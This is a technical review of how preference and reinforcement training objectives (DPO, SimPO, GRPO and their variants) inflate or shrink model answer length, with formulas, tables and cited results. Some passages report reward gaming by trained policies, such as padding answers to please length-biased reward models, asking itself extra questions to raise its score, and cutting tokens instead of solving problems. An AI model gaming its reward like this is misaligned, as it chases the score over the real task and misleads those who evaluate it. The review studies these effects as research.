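The two gains differ by about 1.4 or 1.5 points at every size, which is nearly a third of the smallest model's gain but only a sixth of the largest's. Length therefore added about the same amount in each of these models, and the larger ones improved more in other ways.

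DPO can still lengthen the answers of newer base models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech adapted Qwen3 models for Russian. With the 8-billion-parameter version, DPO lengthened answers to a set of hard chat prompts by 49%, from 1,388 tokens to 2,064, and answers to the company's own, more routine requests by 25%. Quality scores rose on both sets. But when T-Tech used DPO to teach the model to follow precise instructions, answers became about 1.5 times as long and the model got no better at following the instructions.

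DPO can also shorten answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO cut the average answer on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 1,254 tokens to 921 when training started from an SFT model, and from 580 to 533 when it started from a model with more complete instruction training. The win rate rose sharply in both cases. Before DPO, the SFT model won only 10% of its comparisons despite its long answers, so perhaps much of their text was unnecessary.

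How much DPO lengthens answers also depends on where the preferences come from. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same answers, one using GPT-4o as the judge and the other always preferring the larger model's answer. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the other model's. According to the paper, the likely cause is GPT-4o's preference for longer answers. DPO's loss was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

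A rival explanation places the cause in the training data rather than in unfamiliar text. DPO changes the policy most on the pairs that the policy gets most wrong. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined the loss on 1,000 random pairs and found that it was large when the preferred answer was longer and small when it was shorter. Training therefore changed the policy more on the pairs that favoured length.

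A large loss on those pairs means that the implicit reward was too low for the longer answers, even though it tends to be higher for longer answers that the policy generates itself. This can happen because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. As the answers in the dataset become less likely, the longer ones have more tokens on which to lose probability, while in the policy's own answers the extra tokens tend to add to the sum.

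### Fresh answers can speed up the drift

If DPO lengthens answers because its training data lacks the long answers the model will later write, one remedy is iterative DPO, which trains each round on newly labelled answers from the current policy. This could help if the labeller marks overlong answers down. But a labeller that favours length would reward them, and each round would start from a wordier policy.

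*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) shows how strong that second effect can be when a model labels its own answers. The winners under the model's implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Subtracting a suitable length penalty from the reward brought the difference to −21 characters. The answers were newly generated, so the result agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that the implicit reward favours length on such text.

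Adding a separate reward model doesn't necessarily keep answers from getting longer. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds. The first round used existing answers, and average answer length on AlpacaEval grew from 1,376 characters to 2,058. The next two rounds used pairs of new answers from the model being trained, ranked by a 34-billion-parameter reward model. Without a length penalty, the average reached about 5,600 characters, nearly three times GPT-4's average.

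Some of the improvement over those rounds was real, at least by AlpacaEval's measure, since the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.6% after one round to 45.5% after three. The uncorrected rate reached 57.6%. But the three-round model scored slightly below the one-round model on two other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues describe the long answers as full of meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. One of their examples is a long explanation of why the moon is visible by day, which includes the claim that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun.

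By contrast, extra epochs on the first round's pairs did not significantly raise the length-controlled win rate. So fresh answers speed up both learning and the growth in length, much as they sped up the spread of lists and bold text in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

The growth is sometimes smaller. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,709 characters after iterative DPO, compared with 5,600 in Liu and colleagues' run. The two runs used different models and labels, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

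Reinforcement learning, which scores fresh answers throughout training, lengthened answers more than DPO did in T-Tech's experiments. Tsymboi and colleagues switched to GRPO with a reward model that favoured long answers and, at first, only a weak KL penalty. The policy learned to raise its score by asking itself extra questions and answering them. Lamparth and colleagues also used GRPO, but their reward model had little length bias, and answers barely lengthened. Training on fresh answers therefore doesn't make a policy wordy by itself, but it gives the policy more chances to learn whatever the reward model favours.

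## Dividing by length in training objectives

Choosing outputs by their summed log-probability favours short answers, but using the same sum as a training reward encourages models to write long ones. Machine translation researchers divided the sum by length to correct the first bias, and developers of preference training later borrowed the method to correct the second.

### Why a sum that favours short outputs trains longer ones

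Suppose a preferred answer has 100 tokens, a rejected answer has 20, and the model gives the tokens of both an average log-probability of −0.5. The totals are −50 and −10, so a search for the highest total would return the short answer. If a developer uses the total as the reward in preference training, the model has to learn to give the preferred answer the higher total. If the rejected answer stays at −10, the preferred answer must rise above −10, which requires an average above −0.1 per token. The typical token probability would have to increase from 61% to more than 90%. Training can also lower the rejected answer's total, but either way it has to close a gap of 40 that comes entirely from the difference in length.

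If raters preferred the short answer, its total is 40 points ahead and the model has almost nothing to learn from the pair. The Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. With the totals multiplied by a β of 0.1, the pair with the long winner gets about 55 times the weight of the pair with the short winner. Training therefore works mostly to make long answers more probable, and the resulting model tends to write longer answers.

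Dividing each total by the number of tokens removes the handicap. Both answers then score −0.5, and both pairs get the same weight.

### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built a training method around this division. SimPO has no reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens multiplied by a constant β, and the preferred answer has to win by a margin γ:

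loss = −log σ[(β / |y_w|) × log p_policy(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) × log p_policy(y_l | x) − γ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. For one of their models, Meng and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 1.6. To meet the margin, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token then has to be 0.8 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes its tokens typically about 2.2 times as probable.

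Meng and colleagues took the average log-probability from beam search, which commonly uses it to rank candidates. They argue that a training reward should match the quantity that guides generation, and that DPO's reward doesn't. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability. This argument applies better to beam search than to chat assistants, which usually sample one token at a time and never compare whole answers. Meng and colleagues themselves used sampling for AlpacaEval, one of their main tests, so the support for SimPO comes mostly from its results.

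They tested the method on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Mistral-Base had received only supervised fine-tuning on public data, and Mistral-Instruct was the developer's own chat model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent.

| Training method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
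| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Removing the division by length hurt quality the most, and Meng and colleagues report that it led to long, repetitive text. Mistral-Base's answers became 26% longer on AlpacaEval and 22% longer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts. Mistral-Instruct's answers became 26% longer on Arena-Hard but 6% shorter on AlpacaEval. Quality fell in all four cases, including the one where answers got shorter.

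The SimPO paper also reports the correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length, measured on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which was close to the value for the SFT model. At 0.82, the model assigns much higher probability to the tokens of long answers than to those of short ones. DPO falls in between because its reference model initially cancels the handicap on long answers. Before training, the policy and the reference model assign the same probability to any given answer, so its implicit reward is zero regardless of length.

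A weaker correlation doesn't necessarily mean shorter answers. Meng and colleagues caution that SimPO's answers are about as long as DPO's or slightly longer, but on AlpacaEval they were 13% to 26% longer in three of four settings and 3% shorter in the fourth. With Mistral-Base, they were twice as long as the SFT model's. As stronger evidence that SimPO doesn't exploit length, Meng and colleagues say that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its plain win rate. But for Mistral-Instruct, they report a length-controlled win rate of 32.1% and a plain win rate of 34.8%.

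Dividing by length removes the objective's arithmetic bias toward long answers, but the model can still learn from the data that raters prefer them. It can also raise its average log-probability per token by adding very predictable tokens. The same division had this weakness in machine translation.

### Comparing equal amounts of text

Even with a reference model, DPO's reward is a sum over tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, a 100-token answer gains 5 points before multiplication by β, and a 20-token answer gains 1. The longer answer seems to have improved more, though the change per token is the same.

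*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes SamPO, which avoids this by comparing equal numbers of tokens. SamPO randomly draws as many tokens from the longer answer as there are in the shorter one, then computes DPO's loss using only the drawn tokens and the shorter answer's tokens. In the example, it would draw 20 of the 100 tokens, and each side would gain 1.

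SamPO usually shortened answers compared with DPO. A 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model averaged 262 tokens on AlpacaEval before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, wrote 250 tokens after DPO and 113 after SamPO. On Reddit summaries, however, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. Lu and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and human annotators accepted 78% of its answers after SamPO and 72% after DPO.

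In the same study, SimPO's answers on the dialogue data averaged only 15 tokens. For one prompt, the preferred reply offered to send links, and the SimPO model wrote just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, which Lu and colleagues suspect is a weakness of asking a judge for an either-or choice. The short answers may be partly due to the training settings, which were nearly the same for every method, while Meng and colleagues stress that each method needs its own tuning. But SimPO doubled the length of answers in one study and cut them to a few words in another, so dividing by length doesn't determine output length by itself.

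LD-DPO keeps all the tokens but reduces the influence of the extra ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, split the longer answer at the point where the shorter one ends. Tokens up to that point count in full, and the log-probability of each later token is multiplied by a number α between 0 and 1:

adjusted log p(y | x) = (sum over the shared length) + α × (sum over the rest)

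Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting α = 0 removes every token past the shared length from the loss. For the answers of 100 and 20 tokens, an α of 0.5 would make the longer one count as 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 tokens.

Liu, Bai and colleagues compared the methods on several models. These are their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent, for two versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Base: tokens | Base: win rate | Instruct: tokens | Instruct: win rate |
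|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167 | 8.4 | 326 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6 | 393 | 40.2 |
| SimPO | 194 | 10.0 | 374 | 39.1 |
| SamPO | 200 | 14.6 | 368 | 40.8 |
| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8 | 308 | 44.0 |

(The Instruct model had already gone through its developer's own preference training.)

LD-DPO produced the shortest answers and the highest win rates in this comparison. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO but report only one setting for each rival method. On the Instruct model, discounting the extra tokens only in preferred answers, or only in rejected ones, shortened answers by about half as much as the full method did.

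The best α was always above zero. For the three instruction-trained models it was 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, with higher values for the more capable models. Some of what raters liked about longer answers was therefore in the extra text, and models learned less when the loss ignored it.

Length-normalised DPO is the simplest of these variants. It divides each answer's implicit reward by the answer's length, as SimPO does with the log-probability, but keeps the reference model. (Lu and colleagues use a similar name for the length penalty in R-DPO, which subtracts a term rather than dividing.) Meng and colleagues found that the division raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-Base but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-Instruct. They link the difference to the training pairs, since the preferred answers tended strongly to be longer in the Mistral-Base data but were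 similar in length to the rejected ones in the Mistral-Instruct data. Lu and colleagues tried a rescaled version on Tülu 2, which reduced the average answer from DPO's 372 tokens to 283, with a slightly lower win rate.

### Whether the loss or the data causes the drift

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO's loss itself biases models toward longer answers. They also accept the explanation most researchers had given, that the longer answer wins too often in the comparisons used for training. To test their claim about the loss, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the longer answer had always won and one in which the shorter answer had. They trained Tülu 2 on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, including school mathematics and instruction following.

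| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer always preferred | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter answer always preferred | 40.6 | 49.7 |

The model had scored 49.7 before preference training, so DPO made it much worse when the winners were short. SamPO prevented this damage, but training on these pairs with SamPO left the score unchanged. The experiment shows that DPO handles the two kinds of pairs very differently, but because the benchmarks measure accuracy, it doesn't show that this lengthens answers.

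Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO overestimating the reward gap when the preferred answer is longer, which gives such pairs more influence. DPO's gradient complicates this explanation, because a pair loses weight as its reward gap grows. The gap isn't always an overestimate either, since the longer answer tends to lose more reward when training makes both answers less likely. A simpler part of their argument, which Meng and colleagues also make, is more convincing. A longer answer contributes more tokens to each update, so it can dominate training.

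Liu, Bai and colleagues argue mathematically that DPO is sensitive to length. They show that the loss responds more strongly to a change in an answer's probability when that probability is small, and long answers have very small probabilities. But this result depends on measuring the change in raw probability. Measured in log-probability, DPO pushes the preferred answer up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, whatever their lengths. The success of LD-DPO doesn't establish that the loss causes the drift toward longer answers, because discounting the ends of long answers could shorten outputs even if the drift came entirely from the data.

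Other evidence suggests that the data is the main cause. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO lengthened Mistral-Base's AlpacaEval answers by 62% when the winners in its training pairs tended to be longer. The increase was 8% for Mistral-Instruct, whose training pairs were balanced in length. The starting models also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap. But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* kept the loss fixed and found that the source of the labels changed answer length.

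The loss also can't produce the effect on its own. When both answers in every pair have the same length, DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO are identical. The choice of loss changes how much the length differences in the data matter, and so far the data looks like the larger cause. Neither the loss nor the data explanation rules out Park and colleagues' proposal that DPO comes to favour length mainly on text unlike its training data.

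### How GRPO's division favours long wrong answers

Reasoning models provide a cleaner test of how a loss affects answer length. Developers often train them on mathematics problems with a simple reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there is no rater or reward model to favour longer answers. Answers still get longer, and this may be partly because the training objective divides by length.

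The usual method is GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, and GRPO computes an advantage for each, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Suppose that two answers out of eight are correct. Each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the advantage of the whole answer. Leaving out a limit on how far one update can go, GRPO then maximises:

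(1/G) × Σ_i (1/|y_i|) × Σ_t r_i,t × A_i

Here r_i,t is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The factor 1/|y_i| divides each answer's contribution by its length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length favors longer answers when the answers are wrong, because the penalty per token shrinks. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. When the answers are correct, dividing by length favors shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push.

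SimPO's division by length has a similar side effect. It lowers the probability of each token more strongly in a short rejected answer than in a long one, which may be one reason SimPO-trained models don't give shorter answers than DPO-trained ones.

Whether GRPO lengthens answers overall should then depend on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts this for difficult training questions, where wrong answers are common. GRPO should keep pushing towards longer answers until the model gets most of the questions right.

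The measured effect is sometimes small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that on 100 school mathematics problems, correct answers stayed at 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The direction fits the theory, but the sample is small and the run was short. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained with a simpler method produced longer outputs when they learned from both correct and wrong answers than when they learned only from correct ones.

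Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. Some had it before GRPO existed. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. This mistake could explain some of the growth in length that researchers attributed to PPO, but PPO didn't lengthen answers when Singhal and colleagues used a reward that fell with length, so the reward also affects length.

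### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and LUSPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In code, a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, replaces the answer's length as the divisor. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets the same penalty per token as one of 100 tokens, and ten times the total penalty.

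When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics, its answers at first grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on the test questions were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, without a loss of accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, lists seven more methods that, like Dr. GRPO, do not divide by length.

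ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers chose a different divisor in *DAPO* (2025). They add up the loss over all tokens in the group and divide by the group's total number of tokens:

(1 / Σ_i |y_i|) × Σ_i Σ_t r_i,t × A_i

For a group with answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, DAPO divides by 1,100 for both, so every token has the same weight. The DAPO paper gives two reasons for this: GRPO gave too little credit to the tokens of good long answers, and it failed to penalize the gibberish and repetition that often appeared in very long bad ones. DAPO's divisor still varies between questions, so tokens count for less when a question leads to long answers. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

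The new divisor added little accuracy. DAPO's developers introduced their techniques one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B, and the divisor raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 41% to 42%. The full system reached 50%, against 30% for plain GRPO. They kept the divisor because it made training more stable and made length grow "more healthily". They also separately penalized answers close to the maximum length, so DAPO's final lengths don't show the effect of the divisor alone.

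Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that removing a similar division made answers longer. Their method, described in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (LUSPO), builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the probability of a whole answer, instead of each token, under the old and new policies. Answers from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model became steadily shorter under GSPO, while GRPO with the same data and settings made them longer.

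Their explanation is the limit on each update. GSPO ignores an entire answer when the policy's probability for it has changed too much, and with the usual settings it drops more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate training, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them. LUSPO multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. The table compares the two methods' answer lengths on held-out questions and their accuracy on AIME.

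| | Qwen2.5-7B, GSPO | Qwen2.5-7B, LUSPO | Qwen3-30B, GSPO | Qwen3-30B, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 11.8% | 14.7% | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2025 accuracy | 11.2% | 13.9% | 59.2% | 76.3% |

These results don't contradict those for Dr. GRPO. Dividing by length pushes correct answers to be shorter and wrong ones to be longer, so removing it can change the average length either way, depending on which effect is stronger. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the two effects roughly balance in ordinary GRPO and that its length bias therefore matters little. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw a clear difference when they removed the division by length, but they also removed the division by the standard deviation, so the two papers didn't test the same change. LUSPO's developers compared it only with GSPO and GRPO, not with Dr. GRPO or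 DAPO.

On the vision-language model, LUSPO's accuracy gains were modest and uneven. It averaged 45.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO, but GRPO did better on two of the six.

### How much of the growth is useful reasoning

Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn against this because a flawed objective can lengthen answers without improving them. But under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't have this flaw, answers also grew at first while the reward was rising. Some of the growth therefore seems to come from the model learning to solve harder problems.

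Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, looked for the length at which longer answers stop helping. They trained three small models many times, with length penalties of different strengths but otherwise the same set-up, and compared the results on mathematics and programming tests. In most cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which got 24.7% right using about 6,600 tokens per answer with a suitable penalty, but 19.5% using more than 12,000 tokens with DAPO's loss and no penalty. Another model, Qwen3-1.7B, did at least as well without a penalty, so a penalty isn't always needed to reach the best length.

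Nohara and colleagues asked each model the same question many times and checked whether its most common answer was correct. The accuracy of the most common answer kept improving with reasoning length after the accuracy of single answers had peaked. Suppose a model with short reasoning gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten and the correct one four times. With longer reasoning, it might give the correct answer three times and seven different wrong answers once each. The most common answer is now correct, but a single attempt is less likely to be. Longer reasoning can therefore help a system that takes a vote among many attempts and hurt one that answers once.

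This pattern could also reconcile the results for LUSPO and Dr. GRPO. GSPO may have kept answers shorter than the best length, in which case LUSPO's extra tokens would raise accuracy. The tokens that Dr. GRPO saved may have been past that length or in answers that were wrong anyway. Neither paper measured the length at which accuracy peaks.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it divides by what | Push on length |
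|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability as a reward | Nothing | Usually longer, often repetitive |
| DPO | Nothing, but subtracts the reference model's log-probability | Usually longer, depending on the data |
| SimPO | Each answer's log-probability by its own length | Usually shorter than the undivided sum, often longer than DPO |
| Length-normalised DPO | Each answer's implicit reward by its own length | Shorter than DPO in Lu and colleagues' test |
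| SamPO | Nothing, but sums equal numbers of tokens from both answers | Usually shorter than DPO |
| LD-DPO | Nothing, but multiplies the part beyond the shared length by α | Shorter than DPO |
| GRPO | Each answer's loss by its own length | Correct answers shorter, wrong ones longer |
| Dr. GRPO | Every answer's loss by the same constant | Removes both pushes; wrong answers shorter than with GRPO |
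| DAPO | The group's summed loss by its total tokens | Removes both pushes within a group |
| GSPO | Each answer's summed token changes by its own length | Shorter when correct answers dominate |
| LUSPO | As GSPO, then multiplies by length to cancel the division | Longer than GSPO |

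## Penalties on length and limits on drift

Instead of changing how a loss counts tokens, a developer can charge the policy for each one it writes. For an answer y with |y| tokens, the reward becomes:

R(x, y) − α × |y|

Singhal and colleagues note that this is the word reward from machine translation with the sign reversed. If α is 0.01, an answer 100 tokens longer than another has to score more than one point higher to rank above it.

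### Adding the penalty to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model whose score a developer could reduce. The method in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, known as R-DPO, therefore puts the penalty into the objective that DPO starts from and repeats the derivation. The ideal policy becomes:

p*(y | x) = p_reference(y | x) × exp([R(x, y) − α|y|] / β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives:

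R(x, y) = β × log [p*(y | x) / p_reference(y | x)] + β × log Z(x) + α|y|

When the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels as before, but the lengths don't:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l + α × (|y_w| − |y_l|))

The length term has a plus sign although it comes from a penalty. It accounts for the part of the raters' preference that the loss attributes to length, so the policy is trained to fit only the rest. With α at 0.01, a lead of 100 tokens adds 1 to the log-odds, so the longer answer should win 73% of the time on length alone. If raters do choose it 73% of the time, training doesn't push the policy to make it more likely. Length-controlled AlpacaEval similarly fits a length term and then leaves it out.

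The penalty also changes how much each pair counts in training. DPO weights each pair by the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected answer being preferred, which is 0.50 for every pair at the start. In R-DPO, with the same α, the starting weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

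"Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization" compares R-DPO with ordinary DPO at matched length, raising β to 0.5 to get short answers from ordinary DPO. R-DPO reached the same length with a much lower β, and its win rate was higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. At the same β, the length penalty shortened answers considerably, while the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge and tends to favour long answers, so keeping the win rate steady with shorter ones is a good result.

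Training was also steadier. After two passes through the dialogue data, the R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model. Its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. The models were small, though, and the penalty didn't prevent the overoptimisation that Rafailov and colleagues observed.

### Four changes to PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of limiting length in the PPO runs on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD:

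- **Stronger KL penalty:** they raised λ from 0.04 to 0.12.
- **Reward scaling:** they subtracted a running average from each reward and divided by a running standard deviation.
- **Dropping long outputs:** they replaced any answer more than 24 tokens over a set length with another answer from the same batch.
- **Explicit penalty:** they added (1 − |y|/N) × σ to the reward, where σ is the running standard deviation and N is roughly the starting model's average length. Every extra N tokens therefore cost one standard deviation of reward.

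The table gives each method's win rate against standard PPO, with average tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Dropping long outputs | 48% (127) | Failed | Failed |
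| Explicit penalty | Failed | Failed | 44% (72) |

On WebGPT, three of the methods cut the length almost in half, and two of those lowered the score by only a point or two. On the other datasets, every run that worked lost between 4 and 9 points. The simulated judge may favor longer answers, which could account for some of that loss. No method brought answers back to their starting length.

In the failed runs, the reward never rose during training. Stricter limits generally made this worse, and a penalty that applied only beyond a threshold failed in similar ways. Singhal and colleagues take these failures as further evidence of how much PPO depended on length. If a reward model's scores rise mainly with length, a penalty removes most of the reward the policy could gain. That explanation fits WebGPT, where length accounted for nearly all of the reward gain, better than Stack, where about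 half of the gain had other sources.

Dropping long outputs can even make answers longer. Nohara and colleagues tried a related method on reasoning models, in which the policy writes 16 answers to each question and learns only from the shortest eight. Answers grew longer than in a run with no length control. They suspect that a policy that never trains on its long answers doesn't learn to avoid the long wrong ones.

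### Why the KL penalty is a blunt tool

A KL penalty applies to any change in the policy's probabilities, whether the change adds padding or corrects a mistake. On WebGPT, the stronger KL penalty, reward scaling and dropping long outputs all led to answers of 120 to 128 tokens, but the KL run had the lowest win rate. On RLCD, tripling λ lowered the win rate by 7 points and left answers slightly longer than before.

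Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a policy's KL divergence and the length of its answers. In their matched comparison, the policies trained with R-DPO had moved further from the reference model and won more often. Raising β shortens DPO's answers, but it also limits improvements unrelated to length.

Reward scaling may work partly by strengthening the KL penalty. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the KL coefficient λ by σ, so it tightens the limit on drift whenever σ is above 1.

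### Penalties that apply only to correct answers

The harm done by a length penalty is easier to measure in reasoning models, because software can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports the results of training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a plain penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps of GRPO, answers to school mathematics problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

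The model's average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the average penalty fell from 0.39 to 0.15 while the average score for correctness fell by only 0.18. Cutting tokens was a more reliable way to gain reward than solving more problems. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern at every penalty strength they tried, with the policy quickly shortening its answers while its task reward fell.

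A common remedy is to penalize only correct answers for length and give wrong answers no reward, however short they are. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared this with rewarding brevity in all answers. Penalizing only correct answers led to higher accuracy and, perhaps surprisingly, shorter outputs. The paper's explanation is that rewarding all short answers makes a short wrong answer score about as well as a long correct one, so the signal to shorten correct answers is less clear.

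Even a conditional penalty can discourage correct reasoning, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the group average. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers out of six. Without a penalty, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. With the penalty, their rewards become 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest correct answer drops to −0.17, so training makes that answer less likely.

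In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) works out when a length penalty puts long correct answers below the group's average reward, for one common design. A correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it is longer, and a wrong answer earns 0. If 8 of 16 answers are correct and half of those are short, the average is 0.375, so a long correct answer is still above average. If 12 are correct, the average rises to 0.56 and the long correct answers fall below it. This happens once more than two thirds of the group is correct. With a milder penalty, in which long correct answers earn 0.9, the threshold is about 95%.

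Vollmer found signs of this in a 10-billion-parameter model. After 40 steps of training, the model scored 43.9% on GPQA Diamond with a median answer length of 1,122 tokens. By step 78, when more groups were above the two-thirds mark, it scored 34.3% with a median of 676 tokens. To fix this, Vollmer raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, so that long correct answers get no push in either direction. But Vollmer did not repeat this run with the fix, so 676 tokens may simply have been too few for such hard questions.

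Conditional penalties also need a clear line between right and wrong, which a reward model's score for a chat answer doesn't provide. Li and colleagues replace subtraction with multiplication:

R(x, y) × 1 / (1 + α × |y| / average length in the group)

With α = 0.5, an answer of average length keeps 67% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 50%. The extra length lowers the reward by 0.15 points if the answer scores 0.9, but by less than 0.02 if it scores 0.1. A poor answer therefore gains almost nothing from being short. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, this method kept the reward gains of ordinary GRPO with far fewer tokens. The analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Many reward models also give negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by a smaller factor raises it, which would favour long bad answers unless the developer shifts the scale first.

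### How short reasoning can get

The same study compared several methods on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and the easier MATH-500. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0% (12,885) | 87.2% (5,788) |
| Fixed limit, 8,000 tokens | 34.8% (6,684) | 87.6% (2,918) |
| Fixed limit, 4,000 tokens | 32.5% (3,419) | 86.5% (1,438) |
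| Correct-only penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4% (9,544) | 76.0% (1,349) |
| Correct-only penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3% (10,412) | 60.5% (1,265) |
| Multiplicative penalty | 44.0% (8,760) | 88.7% (2,405) |

With a fixed limit, the model could drop three quarters of its tokens on MATH-500 and lose less than a point of accuracy, but it lost 6 to 9 points on AIME, the harder test. The correct-only penalties didn't hurt accuracy on AIME but reduced it severely on MATH-500, where answers were about as long as those under the 4,000-token limit, which caused almost no loss. Accuracy therefore depends on how training shortens answers as well as on how long they are.

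*DLER* (2025) argues that the optimisation algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty. It uses only a fixed limit, the simplest penalty, and attributes the poor results of earlier attempts to inadequate training techniques. With better techniques, its models balanced accuracy and length better than models trained with more complex penalties. Li and colleagues' results for fixed limits could therefore reflect their training set-up as well as the limits. DLER's models lost accuracy on some tasks when the training set was small. Its developers recovered the lost accuracy by selectively merging model weights, which left outputs 47% shorter.

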